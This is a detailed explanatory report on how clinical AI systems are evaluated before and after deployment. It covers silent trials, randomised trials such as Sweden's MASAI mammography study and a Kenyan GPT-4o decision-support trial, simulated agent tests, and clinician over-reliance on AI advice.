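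### How live data differ from stored records

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues measured the difference using a model that predicts which inpatients will develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. From July 2020 to June 2021, the model produced daily scores during 26,864 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and only the researchers could see them. They later ran the model again on the same patients' data, extracted from the research archive. Because the patients and the model were the same, any difference in the scores came from the data.

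The AUROC was 0.767 on the live data and 0.783 on the archive. It had been 0.778 on the previous year's archive, so the drop seemed to come from the data feed and not from changes in patients or care. The drop was small enough to be due to chance, but in 46 stays the live and archive scores differed by more than half the scale. Of those stays, 41 included many days on which the live system had failed to run. It failed on 10 of the trial's 356 days, partly because of a fault in the feed that reports admissions and transfers. A nurse can still examine the patient when no alert arrives, but an autonomous system without data does nothing unless its designers have programmed it to call for help.

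Other faults are harder to notice because the system keeps running. At Michigan, the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result itself. Doctors often cancel or change medication orders, so the live feed contained orders that later disappeared from the archive. The researchers switched to records of the doses nurses had given, which change less. Names and codes can change too. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) at Stanford found that an update to the record system had changed the names of medicines during their study.

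A change of units could be more dangerous. A blood glucose of 10 in the units used in Britain is 180 in those used in the United States. If a laboratory switched from American to British units and nobody updated the insulin software, the software would treat a high reading of 10 as a life-threatening low. Tests on archived data may never reveal this fault, because archive staff convert old results to a single unit.

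Stored records can also misrepresent which patients a live system would have covered. Ötles and colleagues used billing-type codes to find inpatients in the archive, but staff can revise those codes during a stay, so the live version used the hospital's census instead. If staff register a patient for observation on Monday and reclassify her as an inpatient on Wednesday, the archive may list her as an inpatient from the start, but a live system relying on the code would have missed her for two days.

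### Procedure and pass marks

A hospital can run a silent trial in five steps:

1. Connect the model to the live feed it will use later, and block it from changing anything. This matters most for agentic systems, and *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* specifies that silent running should prevent the system from altering the patient's clinical state.
2. Hide the outputs from everyone who treats the patients. A separate team can hold them, with a rule written beforehand for what to do if it notices a patient in danger.
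3. Log every input as it arrived, with the time, the score, the software version and the action the system would have taken. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, would also record delays, incomplete inputs, escalations and disagreements with clinicians.
4. Compare the outputs with what happened to the patients, then run the model on the archived version of the same cases. Ötles and colleagues say most changes to the archive occur within 30 days of discharge, so this comparison should wait at least a month.
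5. Judge the results against pass marks and a minimum duration that the hospital set before the trial began.

Xu and colleagues also want a named clinician and a named engineer to be responsible for the decision, and a procedure for switching the system off. Their framework is a proposal without trial results, but these requirements take few resources to meet.

The pass marks depend on the decision. For software that renews blood-pressure prescriptions and receives 200 requests a day, they might be:

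| What the hospital measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Requests for which all required data arrived in time | At least 99% |
| Requests with missing data that the software escalated | All |
| Renewals that a pharmacist judges unsafe on review | None in 600 |
| All escalated requests | No more than 30 a day |

If a pharmacist finds no unsafe renewals in 600, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.5%. Escalations need a limit because software that escalated every request would meet the other safety marks without deciding any itself. The hospital should also apply the marks separately to higher-risk patients, such as those with kidney disease.

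### The trial at SickKids

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed completely in a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. The team had built it for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Some cases resolve without treatment and others need surgery. Telling them apart can take years of repeated ultrasound scans, and some children also have tests that involve a catheter and a radioactive tracer. The model used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys were obstructed, meaning that the child would eventually need surgery.

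From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions. The table shows the results from that period and after each attempted repair.

| Version of the model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stored images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With the child's age and the side of the kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
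| Images only, with files converted to the old format | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Images only, converted and retrained on both sets | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The original model flagged every kidney when it ran on live patients. If it had been ordering further tests by itself, it would have ordered them for all 105 children who did not need surgery. The researchers had chosen a cut-off aimed at 90% sensitivity because they considered missed obstructions especially harmful. The failed model exceeded that target, so a hospital that judged it only on sensitivity would have approved it.

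Kwong and colleagues suspected three causes. The children in the silent trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61 in the stored data. The balance between left and right kidneys had changed. The file format had also changed, from JPEG for the stored images to PNG for the new ones. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney made almost no difference, but converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.84. The paper's results show that the file format accounted for nearly all of the failure, although its abstract lists all three causes together.

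The researchers had found this repair by studying the first trial's patients, so they needed new patients to test it. The second trial covered 202 children, only 28 of whom had an obstruction. The model did well, though it still flagged about half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. The researchers reported a sensitivity above 90% in every group they could assess and took this as support for the model's safety. But the result for girls came from six images of obstructed kidneys. Even if those were six different girls, a perfect score would be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

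Silent trials since then have had mixed results. Kim and colleagues' model for predicting the results of a genetic test for blood cancers had an AUROC of 0.76 on stored records and 0.77 on live ones, despite the change in medicine names. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model that predicted whether children with heart disease would have a long stay ran silently for six months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that its accuracy was about 78%, consistent with the earlier test.

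A system built on a large language model did worse. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. They measured its performance by F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV and is 1 for a perfect system. For current side effects, F1 fell from 0.92 on 263 stored notes to 0.72 on 884 live notes from May to July 2025. The live figure combines three judgements (whether there was a side effect, whether the doctor blamed the drug, and how certain the doctor was), but each had scored at least 0.92 on stored notes, so combining them probably explains little of the drop. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in the patients and in how doctors wrote their notes. A newer model than GPT-4.1-mini, which the system used and which is old by current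 standards, might do better, but the hospital would have to run it on live notes to find out.

Hospitals have little guidance on running silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes an international review, led by the university's researchers, that found no formal guidelines and huge variation in how hospitals conduct the trials and what they measure. Some trials reported measures with no clinical use, and others gave minimal information, without details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, also concludes that methods vary and are not standardised. So if a vendor says its product passed a silent trial elsewhere, a hospital should ask for the pass marks, the number of cases and the list of faults found.

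### What silent running cannot show

Nobody acts on the output during a silent trial, so the trial can't show whether acting on it would help. The problem is worse for software that chooses treatments than for software that makes predictions. Suppose the insulin software would have raised a patient's dose by four units, but her doctor raised it by two. Her glucose the next morning reflects the doctor's dose and reveals little about the effect of the software's. The software's next recommendation also starts from the doctor's dose, so the trial never tests a series of the software's own adjustments, where errors could accumulate. Clinicians can judge whether each recommendation was reasonable, but measuring how well the software controls glucose requires giving patients the doses it recommends.

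A silent trial also cannot show how people will respond to a system's output. When Kim and colleagues showed physicians the model's estimates in cases where the two had disagreed, the physicians changed their estimates only 20% of the time, and never by enough to reverse a prediction. An accurate model may therefore change little in practice, which is why Xu and colleagues hold that success in a silent trial does not by itself justify switching a system on.

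Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had a different problem when clinics in Thailand used it openly. Nurses at the clinics photograph the backs of patients' eyes. They used to email normal-looking photographs to a specialist in batches and usually waited one to two weeks for an answer, whereas the software could give a result during the visit. But when Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses across eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, they found that the image quality the system required conflicted with what the clinics could achieve.

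According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab. Real life was a different story* (2020), Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people without a car or time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed no disease and the trips were unnecessary. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in two hours.

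Rejecting a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, but the patient then has to travel to a specialist. Suppose a system can't grade the images of 20 in every 100 patients with eye disease and detects the disease in 90% of the other 80. If only half of the 20 go to the specialist, who detects every case, the programme finds 72 + 10 = 82 of the 100 cases. A test that excluded ungradable images would give a detection rate of 90%.

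A silent trial using the nurses' own photographs would have revealed the rejection rate and the slow uploads, but not how many patients would fail to travel or that nurses would spend time retaking and editing images. Newer software may be able to grade poorer photographs, but silent trials of any system that escalates cases have the same limitation. Before switching on such a system, a hospital should take a few patients through the whole visit, including the journey that follows an escalation.

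### Cost and duration

Silent running takes staff time and delays any benefit. Kwong and colleagues say a trial needs AI expertise, data storage, enough patients and a clinician who will secure the funding. Checking 600 renewals at five minutes each would take a pharmacist 50 hours. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that such studies in the United States typically qualify for expedited ethics review, but that the reviewers must also decide whether the software is a medical device, which can lead to more oversight. Approval was simpler for hospitals in Britain's National Health Service that tested chest X-ray software silently. Their managers could approve the work as a service evaluation because it did not change patients' care, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.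 The hospitals also used the findings to configure the software and prepare its safety documents, work they would have had to do anyway.

The delay is the more serious drawback, and a hospital can weigh it against the risk of a hidden fault. If a system would prevent four serious injuries a year, delaying it for a three-month trial means failing to prevent one. If there is a 10% chance that the live feed has a fault that would cause 20 serious injuries before anyone noticed, and the trial would catch it, the trial prevents two injuries on average. The trial is worth the delay unless the chance of such a fault is below 5%. The chance might be that low for a product that has already run on the same record system at several similar hospitals, so a few weeks of silent running could be enough. It's less likely to be that low for a new product or a hospital with unusual software.

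A short silent trial can establish whether the data feed works. The fault at SickKids affected every image, so a team that checked the outputs daily could have noticed it within days. A short trial can also establish accuracy if the outcome is common and soon known. Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 139 cases. The Tufts hospitals would see that many sepsis cases in 10 days, while Michigan, which had 188 *C. difficile* infections in its whole trial, would have needed almost nine months. Even after a year, the interval around Michigan's change in AUROC ran from a gain of 0.033 to a loss of 0.056.

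A trial can have enough cases and still be too short. The renewal software would process 600 requests in three days, which might not include a weekend, a change of junior doctors or an update to the record system. A minimum of four to eight weeks would cover more of these events, and the hospital should run another silent check after any major update. Great Ormond Street reported its results monthly, which makes a gradual decline easier to see.

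Ruling out rare harms takes far more cases. To show with the same confidence that fatal errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions, a hospital needs about 30,000 decisions without one, which would take five months at 200 a day but more than four years at 20. Small hospitals can pool their results if they use the same software version and similar data feeds. They can also measure something that occurs sooner or more often than the harm itself. *AI as an intervention* suggests this approach for silent trials. For the renewal software, they could count every renewal that ignores a recorded allergy, whether or not the patient would have reacted. Staff can also find dangerous faults without waiting years for a real case by feeding in invented ones, such as a patient with failing kidneys and a missing blood test, and checking that the software escalates them.

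## Trials that show whether patients do better

A system can pass all the tests described so far without helping anyone. Patients benefit only if its output changes their care in a way that improves their health. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a treatable condition and a model flags 40 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. Doctors would have found 25 of the 40 anyway. Staff act on the flag for 9 of the other 15, and treatment prevents serious harm in a third of those 9. The model has helped 3 patients in 1,000. If its sensitivity rose to 90% and the other proportions stayed the same, it would help about 3.4.

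An autonomous system avoids one of these losses, because nobody can ignore its output. In the example it would treat all 15 patients and help 5. But it would also treat every patient it flagged by mistake, and the treatment would harm some of them. To find out whether the gains exceed the harm, researchers have to compare patients treated with the system to similar patients treated without it.

### Choices in designing a trial

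Researchers first decide what to randomise. Randomising individual patients gives the best-balanced groups and needs the fewest people. This works well if the software runs out of the clinician's sight, but less well if it gives advice, because a doctor who has read the advice on one patient may remember it when treating the next. Researchers can reduce this problem, called contamination, by randomising clinicians, so that each doctor either has the software for the whole trial or never has it.

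Randomising clinicians has a cost. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. The design effect is the factor by which the trial has to grow:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ICC (the intracluster correlation) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians. With 90 patients each and an ICC of 0.0056, the design effect is 1.5, so the trial needs 50% more patients. Randomising whole hospitals suits software that changes how a ward or pharmacy works, but with 2,000 patients per hospital and the same ICC, the design effect is about 12.

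A superiority trial tests whether the new approach is better, while a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse by no more than a margin the researchers set beforehand. Non-inferiority trials suit the many autonomous systems whose main attraction is that they are faster or need fewer staff. A health service might accept software that renews prescriptions in a minute instead of three days if a trial could rule out an increase of more than 10% in serious medication errors. Setting that margin is a value judgement, and patients have as much reason as statisticians to be consulted about it.

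If some clinicians in the comparison group get access to the software, the groups become more alike. This makes a real benefit harder to detect in a superiority trial. In a non-inferiority trial, it can make a worse system look acceptable, so a hospital should check how well the researchers kept the groups apart.

Finally, the researchers choose what to measure. Deaths, strokes and hospital admissions matter most to patients but may be rare or take years to occur. Researchers can get results sooner from process measures, such as whether the diagnosis was right or how soon treatment began. These are good substitutes if earlier research has linked them to outcomes. Lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, for instance, so a trial of dosing software could reasonably measure blood pressure. The link between a better-written medical note and a patient's recovery is much less certain.

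### MIRA's scores in simulated records

Some of the most impressive results for autonomous systems come from simulations, in which no patients are treated. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, the system mentioned earlier that diagnosed more accurately than physicians, in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. MIRA works in a simulated record system. It questions a patient by chat, orders tests, reads the results, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs and schedules operations. A second language model plays the patient, using the history in a real patient's notes. The cases came from a Boston hospital's records for 2008 to 2019.

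In that comparison, four board-certified physicians worked through the same 311 cases under the same conditions as MIRA. MIRA scored 87.8% and the physicians 78.1%. The researchers' method gives 95% confidence intervals of about 84% to 91% for MIRA and 73% to 82% for the physicians, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. A second group of six physicians, four of them still in training, diagnosed 71.1% correctly.

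Part of the gap may come from the study's set-up. MIRA requested about 51% of the blood tests in the patients' original records, compared with 28% for the board-certified physicians. The researchers had removed the panels that let a doctor order several tests at once. Software can easily select dozens of tests one by one, but a person may settle for fewer.

The choice of cases also made the task easier than emergency medicine. Every patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. Ferber and colleagues kept only admissions in which the emergency department's diagnosis matched the main diagnosis at discharge, which removed patients whom the first doctors had misdiagnosed. They also excluded cases whose records held too little information to support a diagnosis. These exclusions were sensible for a fair test with known answers, but a hospital can't exclude such patients.

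In a separate experiment with 80 cases, a modified version of MIRA decided whom to admit. It admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed, along with 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. Because only 38 patients needed admission, the true rate of missed admissions could still be as high as about 8%. A physician also checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions and found that 11 had the wrong number in the dose and 15 had the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. Nobody took these drugs in the simulation, but a system with A3 authority would have sent the orders to the pharmacy.

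MIRA planned its steps with o1-preview, a 2024 model, so a version built on a current model would probably score higher. A higher score still could not show that patients recover faster, because a simulated patient doesn't respond to treatment. Ferber and colleagues expect early use to concentrate on narrow tasks that physicians review, and call for studies in real clinics.

### TREWS and unrandomised comparisons

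Studies of real patients can measure outcomes, but the comparison may be unfair. TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) is a sepsis alert that clinicians evaluate and can confirm. A study at five hospitals included 6,877 patients who met the criteria for sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026), a review of sepsis research, gives the main result as a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies death rates of roughly 14% with quick confirmation and 18% without it.

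Nobody randomly assigned alerts to quick or slow confirmation, so clinicians may have responded faster to patients who were likely to survive anyway. If quick confirmation did cause the whole difference, it would save about one patient in 30, a very large benefit for software.

A hypothetical example shows how this could produce the result. Suppose quick confirmation has no effect. Some patients have obvious sepsis, and 10% of them die. Others have confusing symptoms or several illnesses at once, and 22% of them die. If obvious cases make up 70% of the alerts confirmed quickly and 40% of the rest, the death rates are:

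Quick confirmation: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 22% = 13.6%

Slow or no confirmation: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 22% = 17.2%

The gap is 3.6 points, slightly larger than the one in the study, although the alert saved nobody. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, which removes some of this bias, but not the bias from differences that the records don't capture, such as how ill a patient looked or how busy the ward was. A ward with enough staff to answer an alert quickly probably also gives fluids sooner and notices deterioration earlier.

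The 3.3-point figure could also underestimate the benefit of a quick response if clinicians went first to the sickest patients. Early deaths are another problem, because a patient who dies two hours after an alert, before anyone has confirmed it, can only count as a slow response unless the researchers handle such cases separately.

The study compared faster and slower responses to an alert, so even a causal result wouldn't show how patients would have done in a hospital without TREWS. The result also doesn't support automatic treatment, since the apparent benefit was associated with a clinician's confirmation. Azamfirei and colleagues say that sepsis alerts should not trigger antibiotics automatically.

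A hospital could test more clearly whether the alert helps patients by showing it for randomly chosen patients or wards and hiding it for the others. Some clinicians would object to hiding a warning that might save a life. That objection would be strong if the alert were known to help, but the TREWS study leaves its benefit uncertain, and hospitals without the software already treat every patient without the warning.

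### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, lead consultations. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to a record system with an AI adviser and 51 to the same system without the adviser. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer couldn't realistically switch between the two systems from one patient to the next.

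The adviser used GPT-4o, an old model by current standards. It displayed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions based on what the officer entered. The trial tested decision support, since the officer could accept, change or ignore the suggestions.

The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the adviser telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians, who also did not know, then judged each reported event.

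The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the AI group had lower odds of failure (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The difference was not statistically significant, because the interval includes 1.

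The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the comparison group and 90 in the AI group, while another had 401 and 1,088. AI could cut failures by a fifth everywhere, for example from 1% to 0.8% at one clinic and from 5% to 4% at another, and still have a higher overall failure rate if a larger share of its patients came from the second clinic.

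| | Easy clinic | Hard clinic | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 failures in 3,000 patients | 50 in 1,000 | 2.0% |
| With AI | 16 failures in 2,000 patients | 80 in 2,000 | 2.4% |

The AI does better at both clinics but looks worse overall because more of its patients attend the clinic where outcomes are worse. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide. But a result that changes direction with adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. The uneven split of patients between clinics also shows a drawback of randomising about 100 clinicians instead of thousands of patients.

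In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial was too small to settle whether a benefit of that size is real. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂:

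n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a drop from 2% to 1%, n is about 2,300 per group. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.5 and allowing for the loss of 10% of patients gives a total of about 7,700, not far below the researchers' target of 9,000. For a drop from 2% to 1.5%, the total would be about 36,000. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. In this trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or were admitted to hospital, too few to show that the system is equally safe.

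The process measures improved more clearly. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they rated the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 28% to 136%), and the odds that they rated the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher (25% to 134%). The experts relied on the written record, and officers could copy the AI's suggestions into it, so the higher ratings may partly reflect better notes rather than better care.

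Officers also did not follow much of the advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 cases with a red signal, which marked a critical concern, and rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' responses justified in 28.4% of cases.

The trial arguably tested officers' willingness to follow advice as much as it tested the AI. An autonomous version would have acted on all the good advice, but also on the 42 pieces of advice, about 4% of those reviewed, that the experts judged at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Nobody can tell from this trial which effect would have been larger.

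Other features of the setting may have hidden a benefit. Many patients had infections that get better without treatment, and 14 days is too short to show the effects of controlling diabetes or blood pressure. The clinics already audited their care, which left less room for improvement. The adviser cost about 4 US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. A clinic might therefore adopt it as decision support without proof of better outcomes, but letting it prescribe alone would require stronger evidence.

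### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial, which individually randomised 105,934 women, was large enough to give a clearer answer. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden, but breast radiologists are in short supply. The trial tested whether AI could reduce their reading workload without missing more cancers. A computer assigned each mammogram to AI-supported or standard reading after the X-ray was taken, so neither the woman nor the person taking the image knew which method would be used.

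In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe software that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms receiving each score. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas.

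The table combines screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
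|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The main endpoint was interval cancers, which are not detected at screening but are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are often more aggressive than those found at screening, so their number is a better measure of a screening programme than the number of cancers it finds.

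The researchers set the non-inferiority margin at 20% more interval cancers than with standard reading. At the comparison group's rate, that would allow about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women in return for much less reading. The observed rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper bound was just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the non-inferiority criterion. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although the university's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases".

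The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ (338 + 82) with AI. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain some of this gap. Otherwise, without AI, most of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening round or not at all.

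Treating a cancer that would never have caused symptoms is a harm called overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind never do. The other 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding them earlier probably helps some women, but the published results do not include deaths from breast cancer, which would show how many.

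MASAI did not test autonomous reading of mammograms, because the software could not clear or recall a woman by itself. At least one radiologist read every image in the AI group, and radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, sometimes after meeting with a colleague. The software still had considerable influence, because the researchers told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

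The software made one decision on its own, whether a mammogram needed a second reader, and no clinician approved it case by case. MASAI is therefore good evidence that the software can have A3 authority for this narrow task, at least when experienced radiologists do the remaining reading. All 16 radiologists worked at one unit, and only those with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone.

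Removing the last human reader is a larger step. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening had a risk score of 10. If the Swedish programme had cleared every exam scored 1 to 9 without a human reader, and the same percentages applied, it would have missed 34 to 44 of the 338 cancers.

A different system or cut-off might do better. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored examinations. Sending only high-risk images to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much the missed cancers would grow before the next screening round. Researchers could measure this in a trial that left low-risk mammograms unread and, like MASAI, counted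 interval cancers.

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that the evidence to support AI as an autonomous replacement for radiologists does not yet exist. The average AUROC across its studies was about 0.89, but the likely range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun using AI-supported reading, according to Lund University. England has started a trial called EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and assess whether AI-assisted tools improve early detection, as CNA reported in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

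### An autonomous test for diabetic eye disease

Researchers have tested a system that makes the screening decision by itself for diabetic eye disease. The FDA authorised this system, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, without a specialist reading the photographs first.

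Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. None had a previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. The researchers set targets in advance of more than 85% sensitivity and more than 82.5% specificity for detecting disease that was more than mild. Clinic staff operated the cameras, so the trial tested the software on the kind of photographs it would receive in use.

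For the reference standard, professional photographers took three-dimensional scans of the retina and wider images than the software used, and specialists at an independent reading centre graded them. The software could therefore be marked wrong for missing disease that was barely visible in the photographs it analysed. If specialists had graded only those photographs, they might have missed the same disease, and the software would have looked more accurate.

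The software's sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates exceeded their targets, but the lower end of the sensitivity interval fell short of 85%. The software produced a result for 96.1% of the participants whose images it should have been able to grade. The other 3.9% would need a specialist, a much smaller share than the fifth of images that Google's system rejected in Thailand.

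This trial measured accuracy and had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the software helped patients keep their sight. The case for benefit rests on existing knowledge that early treatment of diabetic eye disease prevents blindness and that many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with diabetes have the eye disease. With the trial's accuracy, the software would find 87 of them and unnecessarily send 84 people without it to a specialist. If only half of the 1,000 would otherwise see a specialist, usual care would find about 50 cases, even if the specialist missed none. The 13 patients the software missed might be found a year later if they came back for another test.

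A later randomised trial tested whether the software improves access to eye examinations. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, studied 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a US diabetes centre. They offered 81 of them the AI examination during their visit and gave the other 83 a referral to an eye specialist and information about why the examination mattered. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the other group.

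The trial's design partly caused that difference, because patients in the AI group were examined on the spot. Follow-up after an abnormal result is more informative. Of the 25 patients who had one, 16 saw an eye specialist and 9 did not. The software made its decision without a clinician, but those 9 patients could not benefit from it until they saw one. The trial did not measure eyesight.

The two studies support autonomy for this task. Both tested the decision the software makes in practice, in the clinics that use it, and one compared it with the care patients would otherwise get. The software's errors are also relatively mild, because a false alarm leads to an examination and the next screening can catch a missed case. The evidence does not extend to other eye diseases. A patient with glaucoma can receive a negative result from LumineticsCore, so a clinic has to explain that the test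 does not replace a full eye examination.

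## When clinicians can rely on a model's output

The eye-disease software decides alone, but most clinical AI gives its output to a clinician who can accept or reject it. Hospitals treat that clinician as a safeguard, so they need to know how well clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
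|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: the patient loses the benefit of good advice |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance: the error reaches the patient | Appropriate reliance: the clinician catches the error |

A clinician whose trust in a system is about right on average can still rely on it badly. Suppose two doctors each review 1,000 outputs, 900 of them right, and that a doctor who rejects a wrong output always makes the right decision instead.

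| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 820 | 880 |
| Right outputs rejected | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 20 | 80 |
| Share of all outputs accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong decisions | 160 | 40 |

Both doctors accept 90% of the outputs, which matches the software's accuracy, and both would probably say in a survey that they trust it. But Doctor A makes 160 wrong decisions, 60 more than the software would have made alone. Doctor A's judgement is only slightly better than rejecting every tenth output without reading it, which would mean accepting about 810 right outputs and 90 wrong ones.

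For the same reason, a high agreement rate in a prescribing pilot can't show that the reviewers are catching errors. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) recommends measuring how well the clinician and the AI perform together, partly because this shifts attention from trust, a concept researchers dispute.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers usually study over-reliance by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians the output of an intentionally biased model. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell, and image-based explanations did not prevent it. That generation of AI is out of date, but experiments with language models have since found the same over-reliance.

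Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025; protocol titled *Trust or Verify?*) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

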